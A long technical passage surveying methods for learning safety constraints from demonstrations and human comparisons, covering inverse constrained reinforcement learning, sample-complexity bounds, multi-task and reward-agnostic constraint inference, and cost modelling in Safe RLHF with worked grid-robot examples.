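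*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) points out that $\lambda$ and $c$ appear only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. The learner can therefore search for the product directly, provided that any multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed. A cost that must lie between 0 and 1 fails this condition. Searching for the product leaves two levels and turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. The learned part is called a reward correction because the agent adds it to the original reward.

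Hugessen and colleagues compared this approach with a standard three-level method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. They trained each version for five million environment steps with five random seeds, and measured how often a run broke the limit and how much reward the robot collected before its first violation. Their best version collected significantly more reward on all four summary statistics, and its violation rate was significantly lower on three of the four.

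The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing a level, because the two methods also used different algorithms to train the robot. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not conclude that two levels are always better. They also tested one robot on sets of demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% broke the limit. Both methods kept the violation rate near zero, and the two-level method's advantage in reward was significant only at 20%.

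### How many samples each method needs

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed both methods in the feasible-set framework that Metelli and co-authors had introduced for rewards. If $R$ is the largest reward, reward correction needs a number of samples of at most the order of

$$\frac{4\gamma^2R^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

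and ICRL needs at most the order of

$$\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt3\,\gamma C\left(\frac{R(3+\gamma)}{A_{\min}}+1-\gamma\right)$$

Both expressions leave out logarithms. $C$ is the largest cost, and $A_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero reward advantage, ignoring its sign.

ICRL has the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ because it must first determine which actions would earn more than the expert's. This requires estimating long-run reward from estimated transition probabilities, and small errors in those probabilities accumulate over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. After $N$ samples of each action in each state, the error is of the order of $1/\big((1-\gamma)\sqrt N\big)$ for a learned correction and $1/\big((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt N\big)$ for a learned cost. Summing either error over future steps multiplies it by another $1/(1-\gamma)$. Setting the result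 equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $N$ squares these factors, so $N$ grows as the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ for reward correction and the sixth for ICRL.

For 25 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a maximum reward of 1, the bound for reward correction is about $3.2\times10^8$ samples. With a maximum cost of 1 and a smallest advantage of 1, the bound for ICRL is about $3.1\times10^{11}$. The difference is larger than the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 here, because the constants also differ. If the smallest advantage is 0.1, the ICRL bound rises to about $3.0\times10^{13}$, because the learner has to distinguish a small advantage from zero.

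A sample in these bounds is the answer to one query about a state and an action. Each answer gives the learner a next state, which a simulator can supply, and the action the expert would take in the queried state, which may have to come from a person. As with the bounds for rewards, an expert who always takes the same action in a given state has to answer very few of these queries, at most 25 on the grid. The learner uses the rest to learn how the environment responds.

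Even that part is usually much smaller in practice. The bounds cover environments where any action might lead anywhere, and they assume that the worst errors coincide at every step. On the grid, where moves are not random, trying each of the four moves once in each cell would take 100 samples. The bounds are also very sensitive to the discount factor. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the figure for reward correction from 324 million to 2.4 million.

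Both formulas are upper bounds, so they do not prove that ICRL needs more data, and Yue, Li and Liu left lower bounds to future work. In experiments on four simulated grids, Yue, Wang and colleagues found that reward correction converged sooner than ICRL, which is consistent with the difference between the two bounds.

### Choosing where to explore

A physical robot has to travel to a state before it can query the expert there, so a poor plan wastes both its steps and the expert's answers. Yue, Li and Liu devised two exploration methods for this setting. The first, Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction (BEAR), keeps an upper bound on how wrong the learned cost could be for each action in each state. This bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ visits. BEAR treats the remaining uncertainty as a reward, runs the policy that would collect the most of it, and updates the estimates, repeating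 until the possible error falls below $\varepsilon$.

BEAR's sample bound has the same order as the bound for a learner that can query any state directly, so having to travel to a state before querying it adds at most a constant or logarithmic factor in the worst case. But BEAR also explores states that no reasonable policy would visit. Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration (PCSE) restricts the search to policies that could still turn out to be optimal. Their estimated cost must be below or close to the budget, and their estimated reward must be high enough to compete with the best policy found so far. On the grid, PCSE would soon stop exploring long loops through the corners.

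PCSE's bound is never of a higher order than BEAR's. It can be smaller when the budget is tight or when bad actions have clearly higher costs than good ones.

Yue, Li and Liu tested both methods on four seven-by-seven grids with eight directions of movement, where 5% of moves went in a random direction. They compared the two methods with four standard exploration strategies, using five random seeds. All six eventually performed similarly, and PCSE needed the fewest samples. PCSE also recovered a constraint in a continuous maze five metres across.

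Even with better exploration, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one in two of the four grids, because entering the cells it missed would have brought no extra reward. The robot still matched the expert's performance, so testing it on the original task would not have revealed the difference.

### Taking the constraint somewhere new

According to the bounds, reward correction needs fewer samples. But a correction is a penalty of fixed size, so it can fail in a new task, as the robot's penalty did when boxes lengthened its detour. Yue, Wang and colleagues give an example on a grid of two columns and five rows. The goal is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.7, and one cell on the direct route is forbidden. A penalty of 3 on that cell is enough at first, because where the routes divide, the forbidden route is worth 1.9 and the detour is worth 2.401.

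In a new version of the grid, the goal is worth 20 and some moves are unreliable. The route through the forbidden cell is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.046, so the robot takes the forbidden route. Doubling the reward alone would have had the same effect, since the detour would then be worth only 4.802.

A learned hard constraint avoids this failure because any positive cost rules out the action. Yue, Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned cost is accurate enough, it keeps the agent from every violation that would increase its reward in both the old and new environments.

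They tested this by training on four seven-by-seven grids where the goal was worth 1 and 5% of moves were random. They then raised the share of random moves to 10% and the value of the goal to 2, 7, 7 and 15. In the new grids, the robot entered forbidden cells when it used reward corrections, but with learned costs, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's.

In another test with a soft budget of 0.015, they changed only the value of the goal. The reward correction stayed safe up to 1.4 and failed from 1.6 upwards, while the learned cost stayed safe at every value up to 2. A simulated two-legged robot showed the same pattern after a 10% increase in reward and added sensor noise.

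Hugessen and colleagues had argued that the simpler method loses nothing in transfer, because an engineer can take the learned term out of the reward and use it as a constraint in the new task, with a newly chosen penalty. Yue, Wang and colleagues did not refute this in their tests, because they added the old correction to the new reward unchanged.

The form of the learned term determines whether it works as a constraint. Potential shaping can add penalties and bonuses to permitted moves, which would make the term a poor constraint. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this risk by discouraging negative costs and pushing the cost towards zero wherever the expert goes. An engineer who wants to reuse a reward correction as a constraint would need to do something similar.

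Learned costs also have weaknesses. With a soft constraint, their size matters again. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a move has a true cost of 1, the budget is 0.8, and the learner has estimated the cost at 0.85. Both costs exceed the budget, so the move is forbidden either way. In a new environment where the move reaches the costly cell only 90% of the time, the true expected cost is 0.9, which is still over budget, but the learner calculates 0.765 and allows the move.

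A learned cost can also be too restrictive. Forbidding everything the expert didn't do would be safe, but it would make the robot useless for most new tasks. Yue, Wang and colleagues bound how much reward can be lost in a new environment when the learned cost is inaccurate, assuming that every policy visits every permitted state with some minimum frequency. One term of the bound contains the factor $SA^{2+1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is about $4.2\times10^8$ for 25 states, four actions and $\gamma=0.9$. The learned cost would therefore have to be extremely accurate for the bound to be useful in practice.

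The safety guarantee covers only violations that would have helped the robot in the original task. If the owner moves the destination to the top right corner, the top row lies on a shortest route for the first time. A robot using a cost learned from trips along the middle of the room could then drive over any weak floor in the top row.

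## Narrowing the constraint with several tasks and unknown goals

A second errand can provide information that repeating the first one never would. Suppose the robot's owner steers it straight along the top row of the grid, from the left corner to the right. After the first detour, 17 cells were undetermined and 131,072 constraints fitted. The new run shows that five of those cells are allowed, which cuts the number of constraints to $2^{12}$, or 4,096. If the middle cell of the top row had been weak, and the owner had briefly steered the robot into the second row just to avoid it, the run would have shown that four cells were allowed and the fifth was forbidden, which also leaves 4,096. Straight runs along the two bottom rows would then bring the number down to four.

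Using several tasks to narrow the constraint works only if the same constraint applies to every task. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

### One limit, many tasks

Kim and colleagues extend the three nested problems of inverse constrained reinforcement learning to $K$ tasks. Each task $k$ has its own known reward $r_k$, expert policy $\pi_E^k$, learner's policy $\pi_k$ and penalty $\lambda_k$, but all the tasks share one cost $c$. The search becomes a game in which one player improves the policies and the other changes the cost:

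$$\max_c\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \max_{\lambda_k>0}\ \min_{\pi_k}\ \big[J_{r_k-\lambda_k c}(\pi_E^k)-J_{r_k-\lambda_k c}(\pi_k)\big]$$

With a single task, this game can end in a constraint that is far too strict. Many algorithms reward the learner for varied behaviour, so its policy occasionally enters every reachable cell. On the grid, the cost that best separates such a policy from the owner's forbids all 18 cells off the owner's route, just as maximising likelihood alone would. Adding the trip along the top row rules this out, because a cost on the top row would now penalise the owner too.

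If the cost can take any value for each action in each state, Kim and colleagues' condition for identifying the constraint completely requires $SA$ optimal experts, one per task, or 100 on the grid. The limit must hold back each expert, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding, and unnecessary if the robot will never have a reason to visit most states.

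Their more practical guarantee concerns new tasks drawn at random from the same source as the old ones. If there are $m$ candidate constraints and each run lasts $H$ steps, the calculation in their proof gives

$$K\ge\frac{2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

tasks to estimate how well every candidate separates learner from expert, to within $\varepsilon$. For six-step runs, the $2^{23}$ candidates on the grid, $\delta=0.05$ and an error of 0.6 in total cost, or 0.1 per step, this comes to 3,927 tasks. Doubling the number of uncertain cells to 46 squares the number of candidates but raises the requirement only to 7,115. With enough tasks, the learner becomes nearly as safe as the experts and earns nearly as much, on average over tasks. An average can hide a rare task on which the constraint fails badly. The analysis also ignores the error that comes from seeing only a few demonstrations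 of each task.

Four well-placed trips did most of the narrowing on the grid, so thousands of tasks may be far more than a real problem needs. Kim and colleagues' own test used ten tasks, each with a different combination of start and goal, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. From one task, the learner inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them also failed, because each had its own false walls. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

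More tasks do not remove every ambiguity. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that a learner cannot use demonstrations to distinguish the states that count as failure from the larger set of states in which failure has become inevitable, because a careful expert avoids both. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A learner that watches this car infers that it must not be within 25 metres of a wall at that speed. A car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 100 metres to stop, so it could obey the same constraint and still crash.

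The larger set is useful as long as the machine stays the same. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) used it to train a filter that overrides unsafe commands. In four simulated systems, the filter performed about as well as one trained on the true safety labels.

### Doing without the goal

The trip along the top row shows that five cells are permitted, whatever the owner's goal was. A learner can infer permission from a safe run without knowing the goal, but it needs to know the goal to infer a prohibition from a detour. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method based only on permissions, called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL).

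They first show why fitting a reward to each expert and looking for a shared penalty can fail. In the earlier example, a driver gains 2 units from the fast road but may use it on at most three-quarters of trips. A driver who makes no mistakes uses it on exactly three-quarters. If a penalty replaces the rule, that behaviour is optimal only when the penalty is exactly 2, which makes the roads equally good. But then always taking the fast road is also optimal, and that breaks the rule. Another driver, who gains 1 unit, would need a penalty of exactly 1, so no single penalty explains both. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each task its own $\lambda_k$, but they have to know the rewards.

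CoCoRL relies on a short argument about mixtures. If policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both respect a budget $b$, then so does a policy that follows $\pi_1$ with probability $w$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise:

$$J_c=w\,J_c(\pi_1)+(1-w)\,J_c(\pi_2)\le wb+(1-w)b=b$$

The same holds for any number of policies and constraints. Lindner and colleagues describe each demonstrated policy by its expected totals of certain features, such as speed or closeness to other cars, and assume that costs are weighted sums of these features. Each policy is then a point, and the mixtures fill the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the points. If all the demonstrated policies are safe, every policy in the hull is safe too, even if the demonstrators were bad at their tasks. A single unsafe demonstration could extend the hull to include other unsafe policies.

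The hull is also the largest set of policies that can be guaranteed safe from the demonstrations. For any policy outside it, some combination of goals and limits would make all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. Staying inside the hull is sometimes very cautious. Suppose two drivers pass through the same roundabout, one speeding before it and the other after it. If each driver has used up the whole allowance for speeding, a route that joins the two fast halves uses twice the allowance, while a route that joins the two slow halves is harmless. A learner that doesn't know which features are costly can't tell the two routes apart in this way, so CoCoRL excludes both.

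The hull grows to cover everything that matters if the demonstrators are optimal, their rewards are weighted sums of the features, and new tasks come from the same distribution as theirs. An optimal policy can always be found at a corner of the true safe set, so the learner needs to see the corners that some goal favours. If the set has at most $f$ corners, then

$$k\ge\frac{\ln(\delta/f)}{\ln(1-\delta/f)}$$

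demonstrations are enough to lose no reward on a new task, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two features, ten corners and $\delta=0.05$, that is 1,058 demonstrations. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features.

A demonstration here means a whole policy, and the learner has to estimate its feature totals from individual runs. With ten constraints, $\gamma=0.9$ and a permitted excess cost of 0.1, the bound is 12,263 runs of each policy, or about 13 million runs in total. Lindner and colleagues also prove convergence for noisily rational experts, but with $\beta=1$ their formula gives 2.6 billion demonstrations in the same example. The formula gives even more for more reliable experts, which suggests that the bound is very loose.

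In a driving simulator, about 200 synthetic demonstrations were enough for good performance at a four-way intersection. The learner saw only left and right turns but then drove straight on safely, because limits on features such as speed can carry over to a new route. When the search found no policy inside the hull, the car fell back on standing still before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward. Methods that inferred rewards rather than constraints usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. Kim and colleagues object that replaying mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. They are right if the features record every action in every state, but the successful drive across the intersection shows that the objection does not hold for all features.

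### Reading the limit off a single run

Engineers who work with smooth motion can get more out of each demonstration. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations that a solution to a constrained problem normally satisfies. Suppose a driver's reward for speed $v$ is $-(v-60)^2$, so the driver would like to travel at 60, and an unknown limit requires $v\le\theta$. The conditions are

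$$v\le\theta,\qquad \lambda\ge0,\qquad \lambda(v-\theta)=0,\qquad 2(60-v)=\lambda$$

The last equation balances the driver's wish to go faster against the pressure $\lambda$ of the limit. If the driver travels at 50, then $\lambda=20$. Since $\lambda$ isn't zero, the third condition requires $\theta=50$, so one demonstration determines the limit exactly. If the driver travels at 60, then $\lambda=0$, and we learn only that the limit is 60 or more. Demonstrations made without regard to what the learner needs may therefore be uninformative. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses this problem by choosing the demonstrations.

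The conditions require only that no small change would improve the run (local optimality), so the person need not have found the best route overall. With several demonstrations, Chou and colleagues search for every value of $\theta$ that satisfies all the equations. A state is guaranteed safe if all those values permit it and guaranteed unsafe if all forbid it. Otherwise it is marked "unsure". The method also works when the goal is partly unknown, but more explanations then fit the demonstrations, so fewer states get a definite answer.

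This approach requires knowing how the machine moves and what form the limit takes. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) removes both requirements. The method learns a model of the machine's movements from the demonstrations. It then randomly varies the expert's actions over stretches of 24 steps and uses the model to predict the results. It keeps the variations whose predicted reward, including an estimate of later reward, is higher than the expert's.

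If the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, each of these higher-reward alternatives must break the limit somewhere, because otherwise the expert could have followed it, continued safely from its last state and received more reward. The method trains a neural network to assign high costs to the imagined behaviour, and uses a simplified version of the KKT conditions to keep the demonstrated behaviour within the limit. Because these examples are imagined, no machine has to do anything unsafe to supply them. The experts and predictions in the experiments were imperfect, but at least 92% of the selected alternatives contained a real violation.

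When Zhang and colleagues knew the form of the limit, they estimated its value using the KKT conditions, the learned model and a single demonstration per robot. The estimate was close for three of the four robots, such as −2.98 for a position limit of −3. For the fourth, it was −2.05 instead of −3, probably because the demonstration was further from optimal.

In four mazes with obstacles of unknown shape, the method learned from about 30,000 steps of safe expert behaviour. The overlap between the true and learned unsafe regions averaged 0.71 of their combined area. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded data, reached 0.43 despite having 7,000 extra steps that could include violations. The comparison used the same total unsafe area in each maze for every method, so it tested whether the methods put the obstacles in the right place, but not whether they could estimate how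 much of the maze was unsafe.

The largest test used five simulated robots and about 50,000 expert steps for each, from 50 runs. ICSDICE had another 200,000 steps of weaker behaviour from which to learn the constraint. The table gives the average number of violating steps in a run of 1,000:

| Robot | What the limit restricts | ICSDICE | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
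| Four-legged | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged hopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The walker still broke its limit about 7% of the time, which would be unacceptable for a hard constraint. The method learned the constraint from safe data alone, but Zhang and colleagues then trained the robots' policies partly on the 200,000 weaker steps, after removing the steps that the constraint forbade. An engineer with only safe demonstrations would have to train the policy in some other way.

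Both parts of the method were necessary. With only the imagined alternatives, the learned constraint rejected every step in the weaker data, including the safe ones. With only the KKT conditions, it was too permissive for four of the five robots. The method also depends on knowing the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward with a learned approximation, violations by the four-legged robot with limited joint speeds rose from 15.3 to 67.0, even in the better of two versions.

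### Experts who want different things

Recorded behaviour often comes from people with different goals, with no record of who had which goal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for this case. The method assumes noisily rational experts of a few types, each with its own weights on known features, and a set of forbidden cells that all of them avoid. The algorithm estimates how likely each run is to have come from each type, adjusts each type's weights to fit its runs, and then adds prohibitions one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does. It repeats these steps several times.

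In their simulation, one type of expert liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The learner received ten runs from each type, shuffled and unlabelled. On a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single known goal. If each cell counts as 0 or 1, the learner got less than one cell in 25 wrong, while the older methods got about six and nine wrong.

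Modelling two types of expert explains little of this improvement. Over 50 repetitions, the error was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 when Shah and colleagues made the same algorithm treat all experts as one type. This difference is much smaller than the variation between repetitions. Most of the gain over the older methods probably came from estimating the goals rather than assuming them.

The algorithm also needs the number of types in advance, and it wrongly prohibited some ordinary cells that neither type had visited.

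## What comparisons can and cannot determine

People can compare two runs even if they can't perform the task themselves. But a comparison depends only on the difference between the two runs' costs, so comparisons alone can't determine the line between allowed and forbidden behavior that a constraint also needs.

### The missing zero

Suppose a language model has written three replies to the same question, and a reply is acceptable if its cost is zero or less. The first column below gives the true costs. Each of the other two columns adds a constant to all of them.

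| Reply | True cost | All costs raised by 1 | All costs lowered by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −0.5 | −3 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Acceptable replies | A and B | A | A, B and C |

Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=1$, a person judges B more harmful than A 73% of the time, C more harmful than B 82% of the time, and C more harmful than A 92% of the time. These percentages are the same in all three columns, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the columns. An unknown constant is harmless in a reward because it doesn't change which reply is best, but in a cost it determines which replies are forbidden. If people only compare replies to the same question, each question can have its own unknown constant.

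One remedy is a reference reply known to lie exactly on the line. Comparing other replies with it shows which side they are on. A reference known only to be safe helps less, because replies less harmful than it must also be safe, but more harmful ones could be on either side.

The other remedy is to collect absolute safety labels. If people label replies with the same kind of noise, they call a reply of cost $C$ harmful with probability $1/(1+e^{-C})$, as if they were comparing it with a reply of cost zero. They would call B harmful 38% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over 100 independent labels correctly classifies B as safe with at least 95% probability. With enough labels, the fraction that are "harmful" also gives B's cost, and comparisons then give the costs of A and C.

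If the learner doesn't know how noisy people are, comparisons don't determine the scale of the costs either, but a constraint does not depend on the scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) covers a harder case in which each response has its own average quality and its own spread. Comparisons determine neither the level nor the overall scale, but asking whether a response exceeds each of two thresholds determines both. For example, if 84% of answers put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, the only bell curve that fits has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

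### Separate judgements of help and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a language model using labels of this kind and separate comparisons of helpfulness and harm. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward to people's comparisons of a model's responses and then train the model to earn more of it. RLHF usually relies on a single overall comparison, so someone comparing a detailed answer to a dangerous question with a polite refusal has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and people weigh them differently. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that even clinicians' overall preferences are a poor proxy for clinical safety.

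Dai and colleagues split the question, following the method of an earlier dataset called BeaverTails. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings supplied the reward, and the harmlessness rankings and the labels together supplied the cost. For a pair in which annotators judged $y$ more harmful than $y'$, the cost model minimises

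$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y)-C(y')\big)-\log\sigma\big(s\,C(y)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s'\,C(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are $+1$ for a response labelled unsafe and $-1$ for a safe one. The last two terms treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary response of cost zero, which nobody has to write.

Annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from a small model, Alpaca-7B, fell from 53% to 2.5% on the evaluation questions, and human judges also rated it more helpful. However, the training limits only the average harmfulness score, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that it doesn't formally guarantee that the finished model stays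 within that limit.

The two kinds of feedback can also conflict. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example with a very safe response of cost −0.9, an unsafe response, and a third that annotators label safe but always judge more harmful than the first. With two comparisons for every label, the best-fitting cost for the third response is about 0.1, which wrongly classifies it as unsafe. This happens because a unanimous verdict implies a large gap in cost under the Bradley–Terry model. But the result depends on the weighting. The formula above counts a response's label once for every pair it appears in, so there is one label per comparison, and the best fit is then −0.45, which is safe.

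A learner can manage without comparisons of harm, but it always needs labels or a known reference to locate the line between safe and unsafe behavior. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) trained simulated robots using only yes-or-no safety labels and comparisons of reward, because comparisons of cost are scarce and expensive to collect. Their method outperformed existing ones, including some that had access to the true reward and cost. When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with a classifier of safe and unsafe responses, however, training reduced harm much less.

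### Rare, large costs

Enforcing a hard constraint requires knowing only which behavior is allowed and which is forbidden. A soft constraint limits the average cost, so the sizes of the costs matter as well. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that the Bradley–Terry model tends to get these sizes wrong. In robotics, most runs have low costs and a few have very high ones, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others. The costs inferred with the model are distributed more symmetrically.

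Suppose nine runs in ten end 1 below the limit and the tenth ends 12 above it. The average is 0.3 above the limit, so the policy breaks the constraint. A learner that estimates the tenth run at 6 above the limit calculates an average 0.3 below the limit and accepts the policy.

Labels do little to correct this error. For an unsafe run with estimated cost $\hat C$, the label adds $-\log\sigma(\hat C)$ to the training loss. The slope of this term pushes the estimate up, but its size falls from 0.5 at $\hat C=0$ to 0.018 at $\hat C=4$. Once the learner confidently classifies a run as unsafe, the label does almost nothing to raise the estimated cost further.

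Li and colleagues add a "dead zone" of width $w$ above the line and replace the term with

$$-\log\sigma(\hat C-w)$$

With $w=1$, the slope rises to 0.73 at $\hat C=0$ and to 0.047 at $\hat C=4$. From the same starting point, this loss provably gives every unsafe run a higher cost at every stage of training. While the robot is learning its policy, people label a small batch of new runs, and the learner adjusts $w$ to bring the predicted share of unsafe runs closer to the labelled share.

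The table shows the average true cost of the trained robots on six simulated tasks. The last column comes from a robot that was given the true costs.

| Task | Limit | Standard Bradley–Terry | With dead zone | True costs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5 | 5.58 | 4.66 | 4.82 |
| Two-legged walker | 5 | 4.91 | 4.62 | 4.88 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.89 | 4.85 | 5.03 |
| Reaching a goal | 20 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 20.70 |
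| Pushing an object | 35 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 36.17 |
| Pressing buttons | 40 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 38.25 |

The standard model exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, while the new method stayed within it on all six. But the robots earned less reward with the new method on every task, about 22% less when pushing an object. With the dead zone but without the new labels, the method exceeded the limit on both tasks where Li and colleagues tested this, with costs of 22.70 for reaching a goal and 37.48 for pushing. The width of the dead zone also mattered, since 0.1 was too small to help much and 2 made the robots overcautious.

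Li and colleagues assume that people never err or contradict themselves. Under that assumption, a comparison shows only which run is worse, and a label shows only which side of the line a run is on. Stretching the positive costs would change none of the answers, so the feedback can't determine an average cost. The dead zone adds an assumption about the size of the large costs. Matching the share of unsafe runs tests where the line is, not how far beyond it the worst runs lie.

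### How many comparisons are enough

Noisy comparisons do contain information about size, because people agree more often when the gap is larger. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how fast a learner can extract it when the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Let $x_i$ be the features of the option a person chose in comparison $i$, minus the features of the option they rejected. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of weights that makes the $n$ observed answers most probable:

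$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)$$

If the comparisons vary every feature enough to determine its weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top x_i\big)^2}\;\le\;C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The left side is the typical error in the estimated reward gap between two options that people compared. It falls as $1/\sqrt n$ and grows roughly as $\sqrt d$. The same analysis applies to a cost, apart from its missing zero.

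The factor $\kappa$ depends on the largest reward gap $G$ between two options:

$$\kappa=2+e^G+e^{-G}$$

$\kappa$ is about 5 for a gap of 1 and 150 for a gap of 5. The bound on the number of comparisons grows with $\kappa^2$, so it rises about 875-fold. Lopsided comparisons are uninformative because people choose the better option 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, and telling those rates apart takes a great many answers. Comparing a catastrophe with a harmless run therefore reveals very little about how bad the catastrophe is.

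Comparing options of similar quality avoids much of this waste. For instance, a learner could use intermediate options to split a gap of 6 into six gaps of 1 and measure each one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use a related idea to train language models. The second response in each comparison comes from a model that their algorithm periodically replaces with a better one. The number of comparisons needed then grows polynomially with the reward range instead of exponentially.

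### Coverage and pessimism

The error bound covers only the kinds of gaps that people compared. If only 1% of comparisons vary a feature, and those comparisons vary nothing else, the bound on the error in that feature's weight is ten times the bound above. Zhu and colleagues prove by example that a learner that ignores this can make serious errors. We can translate their example to the robot on the grid, where crossing the weak floor is worth −1 and stopping gently at the end is worth 0.1.

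| Route | Crosses the weak floor | Stops gently | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

The owner compares routes 1 and 2 over and over, but compares routes 2 and 3 only once, with a 27% chance of picking the worse route. If the owner does pick the worse route, the learner has no other evidence about crossing the floor, so the maximum-likelihood estimate makes crossing valuable. The robot then crosses the floor and loses at least 1 unit compared with route 4. More comparisons of routes 1 and 2 do not help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays at 0.1 or more however large $n$ becomes.

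A pessimistic learner judges each route by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the answers. Only one comparison in $n$ concerns crossing the floor, so the uncertainty about its weight never shrinks, and routes 1 and 2 keep a poor worst case. The uncertainty about gentle stopping falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Route 3 serves as the reference, with a value of zero, so the robot can identify route 4 as better once it has enough data. In general, the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most of the order of

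$$\Lambda\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\Lambda$ is large if the comparisons say little about how the best policy differs from the reference. A pessimistic learner therefore needs good data about the best behaviour, but not about every bad one. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ in the worst case. For a constraint, the equivalent of pessimism is to assume the highest plausible cost, so that the robot stays off any floor it knows too little about.

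Pessimism is not always necessary. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from a reference model, normally the version they started with. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the plain estimate is good enough under this penalty. If the comparisons cover the best policy, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ in the penalised objective takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy changes the reference model's probability of any response by at most a factor of $e^k$, where $k$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. A mistaken estimate therefore can't make the model put all its probability on one bad response.

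The same property is a drawback for a hard constraint. With $k=1$, a forbidden response that the reference model gives 1% of the time keeps a probability of at least 0.37%, even if the learner has an exact estimate of how bad it is.

### Exploring first and asking later

Good coverage depends on which behaviour people see. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose that behaviour. The learner first explores on its own to learn how the environment responds. It then chooses pairs of policies that differ most in the features earlier pairs have covered least. People compare the resulting runs in one batch, and the learner uses their comparisons to estimate the reward and plans with that estimate.

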